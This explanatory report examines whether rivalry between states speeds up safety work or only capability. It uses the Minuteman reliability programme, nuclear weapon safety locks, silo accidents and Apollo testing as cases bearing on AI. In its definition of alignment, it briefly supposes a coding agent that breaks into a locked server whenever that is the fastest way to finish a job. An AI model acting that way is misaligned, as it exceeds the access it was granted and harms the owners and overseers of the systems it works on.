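# Does geopolitical competition speed up safety research or only capabilities?

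## The question and the terms it needs

Governments spend heavily on a technology when a rival state is developing it too. The Soviet Union and the United States did so with missiles and spaceflight from the late 1950s, and the United States and China are doing so now with artificial intelligence. The money goes partly to capability and partly to safety. Capability is what a system can do, such as a rocket's range and payload or the tasks an AI model can complete. Safety is the work of keeping the system from doing unacceptable harm. The question is how rivalry affects safety work, and whether that work keeps pace with capability.

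Officials who want to win an AI race sometimes ask for safety research as well as capabilities. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The introduction describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls victory imperative, "just like we won the space race" (reprinted in part by CNAS, a Washington think tank, 2025). *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the strategy also includes investment in interpretability (finding out why a model produces the outputs it does), control and robustness. The stated reason is that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work.

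The question of whether rivalry speeds up safety research has no yes-or-no answer, partly because a race can double what a country spends on safety and still leave safety with a smaller share of the total. An optimist and a pessimist can then both correctly cite the same spending figures. The answer also depends on what "safety" means, since people often stretch the word to cover work on making a machine dependable.

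### The space race in dates and dollars

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the United States founded its civilian space agency, NASA, the next year. In 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, and President John F. Kennedy set his country the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Jones (2015) observes in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* that safety came third in Kennedy's wording, after the goal and the deadline. The Apollo programme met the goal in July 1969. NASA's next big crewed project, the Space Shuttle, first flew in 1981. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

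NASA's funding rose steeply during the space race. Its budget authority, the sum Congress allows an agency to commit, went from $331 million in 1959 to $5,250 million in 1965, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. NASA's share of total federal outlays, the money actually paid out, rose from 1.2% in 1962 to a peak of 4.4% in 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Percentage Distribution of Outlays by Agency*. It then fell to 1.9% in 1970, 1.0% in 1975 and 0.9% by the end of the decade.

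NASA's share had already fallen to 2.3% in fiscal 1969, which ended a few weeks before the first Moon landing. That timing only partly fits the usual explanation for the drop, repeated in The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget*, that space lost political support after the United States had won. Funding may have fallen early because most of the expensive hardware had already been designed and built. Rivalry may still have caused the earlier rise in funding.

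These figures are for NASA as a whole. They show that a contest between states can multiply an agency's budget many times over in six years, but not how much of the increase went to safety.

### Reliability is not safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it was built to do when someone uses it. A missile that launches every time its crew gives the order is reliable, but it is unsafe if a lightning strike would also launch it. Another missile might be safe from accidental launch but unreliable because it fails half the time its crew tries to launch it.

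American weapons engineers call these two demands "always" and "never". Brewer (2018) labels "always" as reliability and "never" as safety in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia builds the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, so it has to satisfy both. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on keeping warheads safe and under control, "safety is not synonymous with reliability". Reliability engineers concentrate on what must work in the conditions they expect, while safety engineers concentrate on how things fail, including in a plane crash or a fire, after which the weapon no longer needs to work.

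The numerical standard for nuclear weapons is far stricter for safety than for reliability. Assessors often require a reliability of 0.9 or above, which allows up to one dud in ten, according to NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, a discussion with a former Sandia director. The Department of Defense limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before anyone arms it, and to one in a million for each credible accident. The two standards are not strictly comparable, because reliability is measured per attempt to use the weapon and safety is measured per lifetime or accident.

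It also affects how much testing each property needs. Seven successes in a row give roughly even confidence that a weapon works at least nine times in ten, since 0.9 to the seventh power is a little under one half. Brewer says that showing a single safety subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand times takes about 700 tests without a failure, and those cover only one set of conditions. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, so Sandia's engineers design three subsystems with independent causes of failure, credit each with a probability of one in a thousand, and multiply. Brewer acknowledges that they assert the result from physics, limited tests and expert judgement, because no standard test programme could prove it. A sponsor in a hurry can see reliability improve on the test range, but has much less to observe when this sort of safety improves.

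Safety and reliability can also conflict. Modern warheads contain a "weaklink", a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that engineers design to fail early in a fire, so that the weapon is disabled before its other barriers fail. Every such part must also work when the weapon is used. If a weapon has a reliability of 0.95 and its designers add two parts that each work 99% of the time, its reliability falls to 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.93. Safety features can also reduce capability. Explosives that resist shock and heat are heavier and bulkier than conventional ones, and the Department of Defense accepts that some designs cannot use them.

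Reliability and safety overlap much more for other machines. If the engine of a crewed spacecraft fails, the crew may die, so making the engine more reliable is also safety work, however it is budgeted. In the Apollo program, spending on reliability often did protect people, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of warheads or AI.

NASA grouped safety and reliability work with quality assurance, which covers the standards, inspections and problem reports an organisation uses to check that it is building what it designed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the 1986 disaster, describes a single programme with three functions. Safety staff planned against accidents and judged which risks were acceptable, reliability staff worked out whether components would perform as planned, and quality staff set up procedural controls and assessed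 inspections. A part can match its drawing and pass inspection even if the design is dangerous. A larger budget for the combined programme would therefore be weak evidence that NASA was funding more hazard analysis.

AI requires one more term, alignment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in a report that more than thirty countries and international bodies advised on, define it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, particular communities or society at large. From here on, this report uses the term more narrowly to mean the part of AI safety concerned with making a model pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A coding agent that finishes every job, but breaks into a locked server whenever that is the quickest route, is highly capable and, in a sense, dependable, but badly aligned. A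 model that helps a user build a weapon is aligned with that user but still unsafe, which is why Bengio and colleagues count harm from both malicious misuse and malfunctions under the safety of an AI system.

### Level, share and timing

In an invented example, a country spends 100 units a year on a technology, 10% of it on safety. A rival appears, the budget rises to 400, and safety's share falls to 5%. Safety spending has doubled to 20 units despite the smaller share, so the same budget can support opposite conclusions about whether the rivalry helped safety.

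| | Before the race | During the race | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Safety level | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Capability spending | 90 | 380 | 4.2 |

The safety level, meaning the absolute amount spent on safety, has doubled, while capability spending has more than quadrupled. Safety received 10 of the 300 new units. The growth in the level is the growth in the budget times the change in the share, here 4 × 0.5, so safety researchers would have less money than they started with only if the share fell below 2.5%.

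NASA's total spending shows a mild version of this split. According to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Outlays by Agency*, it more than doubled from $3,255 million in 1974 to $7,403 million in 1986, while its share of federal spending fell from 1.2% to 0.7%. Inflation accounts for most of the increase in dollars, which is another reason not to rely on a level alone.

"Speeds up safety" might mean that the level goes up, that the share goes up, or that safety results arrive before the capability that needs them. In the invented example, the level goes up but the share goes down. Whether the results arrive in time can't be worked out from the table without further assumptions. Suppose it takes 900 units of spending to reach a dangerous new capability and 100 units of safety work to make it acceptable, and that money turns into progress at a steady rate. Before the race, the country reaches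 both in ten years. During the race, it finishes the safety work in five years but reaches the capability in about 2.4. The safety work is done five years sooner than it would have been without the race, but more than two and a half years after the capability arrives.

The result reverses if the safety work costs only 40 units, because it then takes two years and arrives in time, even at a 5% share. A falling share is therefore only a warning, since some safety problems cost the same to solve even when the whole programme is four times as large. Researchers can't start on other problems until they have the new system to study, so no share of spending, however large, can get that work done before the system exists. Spending also produces results less smoothly than this example assumes, because new researchers need training and better AI models may help with safety research.

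Of the three measures, timing most directly affects whether anyone gets hurt. It is also the hardest to observe, because nobody knows in advance how much safety work a new capability will need. Budgets show the level, and some are detailed enough to calculate the share, but they don't show timing. Counts of AI safety papers have the same limits.

### Rivalry, commerce and deadlines

Geopolitical rivalry is competition between states for power or prestige. Apollo is one of the purest examples in history, and the officials leading it were not seeking profit. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, James Webb, the head of NASA, told Kennedy that the lunar landing was one of the agency's top priorities. Kennedy wanted it to be the top priority for the whole government, according to the Kennedy Library's account in Spaceflight Now's *JFK Library releases White House tape on space race*. He said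 everything should be tied to "getting onto the moon ahead of the Russians", according to the excerpt in The Christian Science Monitor's *JFK White House recordings*.

Commercial competition is the contest between firms for customers and revenue. Schedule pressure is the pressure to meet a date or a launch rate, and it can come from a rival, a budget or a customer. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed "unrelenting pressure" from an accelerating flight schedule, among other failings, but at the time of the accident the race to the Moon had been over for more than sixteen years. Jones recounts that NASA was trying to deliver the quick turnarounds and cheaper launches it had promised. *Challenger* is good evidence about how a schedule can affect safety, but using it as evidence about rivalry between states would require showing that the schedule came from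 a rival.

The source of a deadline also affects what else a project can give up. Jones describes performance, cost and delivery date as the "iron triangle" of project management, in which improving one means sacrificing another, and he counts reliability as part of performance. When rivalry sets the date, the government may also be willing to pay more, as Congress was in the early 1960s, and managers can buy extra tests without moving the launch. When the date and the budget are both fixed, managers can meet them by cutting tests. Two projects under equal time pressure may therefore treat safety quite differently.

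American AI companies face several kinds of pressure at once. The US government describes a race with China, the companies compete with one another for customers, and each product has a release date. Bengio and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as a situation in which competition drives actors to keep reducing precautions to gain an advantage. This definition fits states and firms equally well, so it is easy to present evidence about one as evidence about the other. A rough way to tell whether a pressure is geopolitical is to imagine that the rival state did not exist. Without the Soviet Union, Apollo would have lost most of its reason for a 1969 deadline. The Shuttle would have kept most of its 1985 flight schedule, though the armed forces were among its customers. Without a Chinese rival, American AI companies would still compete with each other, probably with less help from their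 government.

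## Missile reliability after Sputnik

The American nuclear missile programme is the strongest historical example of rivalry encouraging careful engineering. In 1959 the US Air Force and its contractors set out to make electronic parts about a hundred times more reliable for the Minuteman, which had to wait underground for years and then launch almost at once. By the main electronics contractor's account, they succeeded for more than 98% of the parts. The Air Force had a clear military reason to fund this work, since an unreliable missile is a poor deterrent. It had much weaker reasons to guard against an accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorised launch, and most of that work came later.

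The missile race was under way before Sputnik. President Eisenhower had approved an intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, partly so that the Soviet Union would not be the only country to have one. Sputnik made funding easier to get. Budget cuts in 1957 had slowed the Titan, the second American intercontinental missile, according to a 1964 history of the programme in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In February 1958, four months after Sputnik, the Air Force's missile division submitted its first development plan for Minuteman, and in January 1959 the Department of Defense released funds for more Titan squadrons.

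### Lusser's law

The first ten V-1 flying bombs that Germany developed in the Second World War all failed, according to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*. They exploded on the launching pad or came down early in the English Channel, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, who worked on the V-1, showed how a machine made of good parts could still be unreliable. Jones notes that Lusser probably drew on earlier work by a colleague.

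Lusser's law applies to parts "in series", meaning that the machine needs every one of them. If the parts fail independently of each other, the probability that the machine works is the product of the probabilities that each part works:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts to work, and each works 99.9% of the time, the machine works only about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). Making each part a hundred times less likely to fail raises that to 99%. The guidance computer in the first Minuteman had about 14,000 transistors, diodes, capacitors and resistors, too many for ordinary parts to be reliable enough.

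| Parts in series | Machine works, if each part works 99.9% of the time | Machine works, if each part works 99.999% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 14,000 | less than 0.0001% | 87% |

The law underestimates the reliability of a machine that has backups or can tolerate a few failed parts. Its results also depend on the failure rates an engineer enters. Lusser later moved to the American rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama. He used his calculations to predict that the plan to reach the Moon would fail, and he went home to Germany.

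The same arithmetic applies to aircraft, but Jones explains that an unmanned missile has many more components in series, so each one has to be orders of magnitude more reliable. Butz reports in *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* (1964) that two senior missile engineers thought missiles needed much better quality control than aircraft because they had thinner safety margins, no crew and no redundant systems. The Air Force could also fly a new aircraft several times before accepting it, and mechanics could replace whatever broke, but a missile flies only once.

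The Air Force was already having trouble with electronics in its aircraft. The B-58 bomber of the 1950s had twelve times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17, according to Air Force Systems Command's mid-1960s report *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*. Complex post-war equipment often ran for only minutes between failures. Transistors were better than vacuum tubes, but designers kept adding parts faster than the parts improved.

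### Early test failures

Five Atlas missiles failed in a row about six months before the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, was due to enter service. Butz recounts that the Secretary of Defense then called the programme's head, General Bernard Schriever, and the contractors to a meeting about "our" problem. Corona, the first American photoreconnaissance satellite, failed more than a dozen times in a row before it returned a picture, according to L. Parker Temple's history of high-reliability electronics (IEEE Press, 2013).

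Missile reliability improved. Schriever told Congress in July 1961 that the Thor, a medium-range missile, had succeeded in 23 of 26 attempts once its early troubles were over. By April 1964, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only nine of 140 Thor launches had failed. Intercontinental missiles did less well. Butz reported that each type had succeeded in more than 60% of its firings by May 1964, but this cumulative figure includes the bad early years and so understates how reliable the later missiles were. These are also the programme's own numbers, published in a magazine issue celebrating the programme's anniversary.

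Minuteman started better than its predecessors. On its first flight, in February 1961, all three stages and the guidance system worked. No major American missile had previously succeeded on a first flight with all its systems aboard. The first launch from a silo, that August, ended in an explosion when the second stage fired too early, but the next, in November, succeeded.

### The Minuteman parts programme

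A missile in a silo had to launch at the first sign of an attack, but its gyroscopes, the spinning devices that keep track of direction, took hours to warm up. The Air Force therefore had to keep much of the guidance system running all the time, possibly for years. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), a reprint of a September 1960 report, gives this as the reason for the whole reliability effort.

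Keeping a missile's computer running continuously is even harder than getting it through a single flight. If each of its 14,000 parts fails on average once in a million hours (more than a century), some part will fail about every 71 hours. If the parts are a hundred times more reliable, the average time between failures rises to about 7,100 hours, or nearly ten months. The computer would still need some repairs over years of running, but a crew could keep most of its missiles ready most of the time.

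Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that built the guidance system, proposed to achieve that factor of a hundred by monitoring production at its suppliers. It stationed its own specialists in each component maker's plant, gave every component a serial number and recorded its manufacturing history. Engineers could then trace a weakness found in a test to a particular manufacturing process.

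For the first Minuteman, Autonetics relied heavily on life testing, which means running large numbers of parts until enough fail to reveal the failure rate. Parks (1966) explains in *The Story of Microelectronics*, a book about Autonetics' work, that this was impractical for Minuteman II. The required failure rates were so low that engineers would have needed "astronomically large samples" of each component, and the schedule left no time for it. Suppliers instead subjected samples to unusually high stress so that many would fail quickly. Autonetics' laboratories worked out the cause of each kind of failure, the supplier changed the design or the process, and the next batch went through the same stress. Engineers measured progress by the fall in the number of failures from one round to the next.

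By late 1965 about 200,000 Minuteman II components had gone through failure analysis. Some causes of failure were obscure. Gold wires bonded to aluminium inside integrated circuits were coming loose, sometimes only intermittently, because the two metals slowly diffused into each other and formed brittle compounds when warm. One manufacturer's diodes leaked current because their plastic casing contained ammonia. Forty-five scientists, engineers and technicians did this work at Autonetics, including fifteen with doctorates.

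In this case, a tight schedule led to a better test method instead of less testing. The Air Force could do this because it had funding as well as a deadline.

The same pressure influenced the early development of the integrated circuit, which puts a complete electronic circuit on one piece of material. In 1958 the Air Force asked for devices at least ten times more reliable than existing components, and much smaller. The Army and Navy were backing rival approaches to miniature electronics, but the Air Force rejected both because they did too little to improve reliability. Air Force Systems Command called miniaturisation "the lesser problem". Minuteman II became the first major weapon to use integrated circuits extensively.

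Parks reports that every component in the first Minuteman met or beat the Air Force's reliability goal, and that more than 98% of them improved by a factor of 100. *The Minuteman Approach to System Reliability* also reports that the missile had so far met all its system reliability requirements. Both accounts come from people who had worked on the missile or sold parts of it, and neither says how many Minutemen would have reached their targets in a war. Still, other buyers evidently trusted the parts. Temple found that engineers used "Minuteman reliability" to describe electronic components well into the 1970s, and the Air Force based its standards for satellite parts on Minuteman's methods.

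The gains did not transfer automatically to new designs, because each advance in capability meant proving a new set of parts. When the computer firm UNIVAC joined the Minuteman III programme, it received a list of preferred parts with a good record on earlier versions. According to an engineer's recollections published by the VIP Club, a group of retired employees, hardly any of the semiconductors on the list were usable, because the new design needed more recent technology.

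The cost of reliability is much harder to establish. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the whole ballistic missile programme at about $17 billion by 1964, but that figure includes missiles, factories, test ranges and silos, and does not separate out reliability work. Government accounts would also omit some of the spending. Electronic Industries (1960), a trade magazine, remarked that parts makers were often putting up "a goodly share" of their own funds, because they kept the rights and expected to sell ultra-reliable components to other customers. Minuteman is therefore good evidence that rivalry raised the amount spent on reliability, but not evidence about reliability's share of total spending.

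### Why the Air Force paid

In February 1960, Strategic Air Command, which would have had to fire the missiles, explained to manufacturers why it cared about reliability. Anderson (1960), in *What Reliability Means to SAC*, asked them to imagine that the command wanted a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 enemy targets. He assumed that any missile that worked would destroy its target. At 80% reliability, the command would need two missiles per target, or 400 in total, since both would fail only 4% of the time. At 40% reliability, it would need six per target, or 1,200 in total.

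The 800 extra missiles would have to be ones that survived a Soviet first strike, because the command did not expect permission to fire until after one. Anderson thought that perhaps 5 or 10% of the force would be left. At 10%, having 800 more missiles after a strike would mean buying, staffing and maintaining 8,000 more before it. According to DuPre (1962), in *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole*, Minuteman was expected to cost about a third of the $2 million price of an Atlas or Titan, so 8,000 of them would have cost more than $5 billion, not counting the silos. Anderson stressed that his figures were invented for illustration, but they show why a very expensive parts programme could look cheap.

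Anderson also wanted proof from testing that the missiles were reliable. If 16 of 20 test missiles succeed, the measured reliability is 80%, but a planner who wants to be 90% confident can count on only about 65%, and so needs three missiles per target instead of two. He told the manufacturers that "confidence can be more vital than basic reliability", and that skimping on demonstrations was a false economy.

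Flight tests were the best way to assess a missile's reliability. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, an abstract in the journal *Operations Research*, argued that no laboratory could reproduce the mix of stresses on a missile, but that a programme of test flights could give useful estimates for the whole machine. The evidence was never complete, because Strategic Air Command did not have permission to launch from most of its operational sites, and Anderson doubted that he could learn enough about a missile based in Wyoming from one developed in Florida and demonstrated in California. But an exploding Atlas was hard to overlook, and everyone involved had a reason to prevent another explosion.

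Minuteman supports the fairly narrow claim that rivalry leads governments to fund the reliability they need to compete, at least when the buyer can see failures and has the money to fix them. Without the Soviet Union, the Air Force would have had little reason to keep a thousand guidance systems running underground. The benefits also extended beyond missiles, since General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Minuteman programme, went on to direct Apollo.

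### Safety that deterrence could do without

Even a missile with perfectly reliable parts can be fired without permission. The first serious push for locks on nuclear weapons came from Congress. Members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe in late 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with very little to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code, to be installed on American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

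Many military commanders disliked the idea of code locks, because a lock was one more part that had to work before a weapon could fire, and the code might not arrive in time during a war. Strategic Air Command resisted longer than the forces in Europe. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, later wrote that the command had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this, but nobody disputes that the command worried more about missiles failing to fire when ordered than about unauthorized launches.

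Protection against accidental detonation developed in a similar way. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The Department of Defense set its current numerical limits on accidental detonation in 1968, after two more B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed, one in Spain and one in Greenland. Sandia then developed weaklinks and matching barriers that could meet these limits, and the first bomb with the full design entered service in 1977.

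That was twenty years after Sputnik, and it covered only new weapons. Sandia's safety managers spent years pressing the armed services to refit or retire the older ones. The Air Force generally preferred to spend its money on new weapons, and refitting a bomb also meant taking it off alert. When a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the stockpile for Congress in 1990, only about half of the weapons had the modern design.

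Even at the height of the arms race, some safety research went ahead because weapons could not be kept ready without it. Between 1958 and 1961, while the United States had suspended nuclear tests, Los Alamos ran secret experiments to check that a bomb would not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosives went off at a single point, as they might in a crash. The experiments were needed partly because the armed forces wanted sealed weapons that could sit fully assembled on bombers on alert, and those weapons created the hazard.

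Accidental launch is another mixed case. Early readers of the plans for Minuteman worried that an animal might gnaw through an underground cable and start a war. DuPre reports that the Air Force said damage to the cable would set off an alarm and shut the system down, and that Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert considered an accidental launch impossible. These public reassurances are weak evidence about the design, but the Air Force also paid for a serious study of the problem. In 1961 and 1962 H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories examined Minuteman's launch controls and devised fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards through every combination of failures and mistakes that could cause it. If an accident requires several independent faults at once, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, as Sandia's engineers do for their three safety subsystems.

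The Air Force had its own reasons to fund Watson's study, since a deterrent that might start a war by accident is a poor one. Unreliable parts produced dud missiles on the test range every few weeks, but an accidental launch might never happen, so a commander who skimped on preventing one could go a whole career without seeing any difference. Much the same problem arises when judging which AI safety work a rival has reason to pay for.

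### Silo accidents and system safety

In December 1960, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was lowering a fuelled Titan I into its silo when a hydraulic valve in the elevator failed. The missile, which had been in working order, dropped five times faster than intended. Its tanks ruptured, and the explosion damaged the facility beyond economical repair. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the valve "an otherwise insignificant component".

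Further explosions destroyed four Atlas missiles in their silos in New Mexico and Oklahoma between June 1963 and May 1964. To save time, the Air Force had built missiles, fuelling systems and silos at the same time, with different contractors responsible for each, and many hazards came from how the pieces worked together. Aviation engineers had traditionally flown a machine, found its faults and fixed them. That approach made less sense for a silo full of liquid oxygen and kerosene, where the first failure could destroy the entire installation.

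The response was system safety, which requires engineers to look for hazards in the whole system, including its operators and maintenance crews, from the start of its design, and to remove or control them before anyone builds it. The Air Force's missile division first asked its contractors for a formal system safety programme in 1962, and the Air Force extended the requirement to other systems the next year. The Department of Defense adopted a common standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969.

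Better parts alone could not have prevented every silo accident, as the worst one shows. In August 1965, a fire killed 53 workers at a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, during construction work to upgrade the site. Investigators concluded that a welder had accidentally struck a hydraulic hose and that the spraying fluid had caught fire. The missile remained in the silo, largely undamaged.

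## Reliability under a fixed deadline in the Apollo programme

Apollo's managers let costs rise so that they could meet a fixed deadline and bring the crews home safely. They used a version of the iron triangle, with cost, schedule and reliability as its three sides. Kennedy had fixed the schedule, and his call for the astronauts' safe return made reliability a priority. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, managers knowingly accepted a much higher cost than a slower lunar programme would have required.

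Rivalry with the Soviet Union set the deadline that put pressure on Apollo's engineers, but it also brought in the money that let them maintain reliability. Seamans (2005) reports in *Project Apollo* that the programme took 32% of the federal research and development budget at its peak. He was NASA's general manager for most of the 1960s, and he remembers James Webb using the deadline to defend this funding. Webb often warned congressional committees that even a small cut would put a landing by 1970 out of reach.

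The Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the Saturn rockets, kept cash reserves for surprises and could pay for two versions of a critical technology, then fly the more reliable one. "We threw money at problems," one of its propulsion engineers recalled in *The Center in the Saturn Years*, a chapter of Dunar and Waring's *Power to Explore* (1999), NASA's history of the centre.

The rule needs one qualification, because going slowly can be expensive too. George Mueller, who took charge of crewed spaceflight at NASA headquarters in 1963, argued that a slower pace would mean paying the workforce for longer, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. That would have been a reason to hurry even without Soviet competition. Apollo spent more than $3 billion a year in the later 1960s, so a month's delay could cost around $250 million if NASA kept the whole workforce on.

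### What the money bought

Some of the money went on duplicate components. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme from 1967, writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that the spacecraft carried three fuel cells to generate electricity, although one alone could have brought it back from the Moon.

Apollo's designers combined valves in series and in parallel, because a valve can stick shut or stick open, and a simple spare guards against only one of these. Suppose that propellant can flow through either of two pipes, that each pipe has two valves, and that each valve independently has a 1% chance of sticking shut and a 1% chance of sticking open. The flow fails to start only if both pipes are blocked, which happens about 0.04% of the time. It fails to stop only if both valves in the same pipe stick open, which happens about 0.02% of the time. Each failure is therefore at least 25 times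 less likely with four valves than with one, though four valves weigh and cost more.

Low believed that testing was the most important reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Engineers made 40 parachute drops and 100 land and water impact tests with full-size command modules or mock-ups. They also considered proving each component's reliability statistically, but this would have taken at least 15 to 20 times as many test articles, so NASA settled for two production units of most items (Levine and McCarty, 1972, *Apollo Experience Report*). Engineers tested one to its design limits and ran the other through the equivalent of two full missions. The command and service module, which carried the crew to the Moon and back, had to pass more than 700 of these certification tests before flight, and the lunar module more than 500. The tests gave engineers good reasons to trust their designs, but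 not measured failure rates.

A component can be defective even when its design is sound, so technicians also shook, heated and cooled the components that were about to go into a spacecraft. Low reports that components failed 5% of 11,447 vibration tests and 10.3% of 3,685 temperature tests. He wrote that if those faults had appeared in flight instead, NASA would very likely still have been waiting for its first landing. Much of Apollo's testing therefore saved time as well as lives.

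Headquarters also hired General Electric to work on reliability and quality assurance, to build equipment for checking vehicles on the ground, and to help fit the rocket and spacecraft together. The contract eventually called for almost 1,000 people, more than half of whom worked on the checkout equipment, according to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*. NASA's field centres welcomed the help with reliability and checkout but resisted having a contractor tell them how to put their vehicles together. Some of their staff regarded the General Electric engineers as headquarters spies.

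It is hard to say what share of Apollo's budget went on reliability, because most of the work was part of larger contracts for stages and spacecraft. The most useful figure comes from Dunar and Waring, who report that tests accounted for half of the Saturn project's cost in labour and materials. Not all of this was spending on safety, because many of the tests were needed to make the rocket work at all. A country that wanted only to beat the Russians with an uncrewed rocket would still have paid for many of them.

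The deadline still put pressure on the testing. In June 1965, component tests for the first flight of the Saturn IB, a smaller rocket than the Moon-bound Saturn V, were about 30% behind schedule. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) warned that late ground tests were making the mission riskier. It also shows that NASA wanted a 90% chance of completing a landing mission and a 99.9% chance of keeping the crew safe, but the reliability figures in the contracts implied only 73% and 96%.

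NASA's reliability goals were inconsistent. Its specification set targets of 95% for each of the three rocket stages, 99% for the unit that guided them, 96% for the command and service module and 98% for the lunar module. By Lusser's law these multiply to about 80%, short of the overall goal of 90%. Marshall's engineers put little faith in such figures. They liked to tell a story in which headquarters asked Wernher von Braun, the centre's director, how reliable a Saturn stage was. He asked five laboratory directors whether it would cause trouble, each answered "Nein", and he reported a reliability of 0.99999. NASA came to rely much less on numerical estimates of risk, with consequences that lasted into the Shuttle era.

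### Marshall's inspections and the 10 percent rule

Von Braun's team had built its own missiles for the Army, and it did not trust contractors to check their own work. Under a method Marshall called "penetration", its engineers gave a company detailed specifications, moved into the plant and watched the work closely. At times a tenth of the centre's staff worked in resident offices at these plants. When Marshall took over the contract for Centaur, an upper-stage rocket, from the Air Force, it assigned 140 people to a job that the Air Force had done with eight.

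The worst dispute concerned the second stage of the Saturn V, which North American Aviation built in California. After problems appeared, Marshall's engineers began taking apart every stage the company delivered and examining every piece. American Spacecraft reports that the inspections nearly halted production and endangered the 1969 deadline. Webb told von Braun to stop, saying that NASA had to trust American industry. At a meeting to settle the matter, one of the engineers held up a rag and told Webb they were finding things like it inside the hardware.

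The compromise was the "10 percent rule", under which NASA would spend 10% of its funding on keeping expertise in-house, partly to check on contractors. In 1965, that would have been about $525 million. American Spacecraft's account draws on a 1965 memorandum and a 1987 interview, not on a budget document, so it is unclear how strictly NASA kept to the figure. The rule was also broader than the safety set-asides now proposed for AI, since it paid for general engineering skill. But an agency that cannot build a rocket stage will struggle to tell whether a contractor has built one properly, and the rule protected NASA's ability to judge that work when the deadline gave managers a strong reason to skip inspections.

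North American was also building the command module. In November and December 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo director who had come from Minuteman, sent a team to review the company's work. According to NASA, the review covered engineering, manufacturing, and reliability and quality assurance, and recommended steps to return the company to the standard Apollo needed. NASA's leaders therefore knew more than a year before the Apollo 1 fire that one of their most important contractors was in difficulty.

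### All-up testing

Marshall's engineers had traditionally tested a rocket one stage at a time. They flew the first stage with dummy stages on top and added a live second stage only after the first had worked. *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* (2015) suggests that at this pace NASA might have made its first Moon landing in late 1971.

In October 1963 Mueller decided that the first Saturn V would fly "all-up", with all three stages live and a working spacecraft on top. He had come from a company that helped the Air Force with its missiles, and Minuteman had been the first to use the method, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. He expected it to save many months and millions of dollars.

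The idea alarmed von Braun's engineers. Experience had taught them not to make more than one major change between flights, von Braun recalled in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. If a rocket with three untried stages blows up, it may be hard to tell which stage caused the explosion, and all three are lost. The engineers took their objections to Seamans, who listened and told them to talk to Mueller, as Mueller remembered in Air & Space's *A&S Interview*.

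Mueller replied that they would learn little from a test with dummy stages. Liquid hydrogen takes up far more room than the same weight of water, so a rocket carrying water as ballast would be much shorter than the real one, and would bend and fly differently. The engineers could fix this by filling full-size dummy tanks with hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it. Mueller's argument persuaded von Braun. Under the old plan, NASA would have flown at least ten uncrewed Saturn Vs and perhaps landed on the Moon with the seventeenth. Instead, a crew flew on the third and landed with the sixth, and von Braun thought a landing in 1969 would have been impossible otherwise.

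*Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963) called for two successful flights of a rocket before it carried a crew. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, had major failures in its engines and in the structure that connected the rocket to the spacecraft, caused by defects that had not shown up on the first flight. NASA put a crew on the third, Apollo 8, and sent it around the Moon that December, although the rocket had made only one of the two successful flights the memo called for. Low reports that extensive ground tests and hardware changes preceded the flight, and Mueller said he had spent about four months examining the decision.

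NASA took another risk with Apollo 8 to save time. The lunar module was late, so the crew flew without one. This left them no second spacecraft to shelter in if the first failed. The crew of Apollo 13 survived in 1970 by sheltering in their lunar module.

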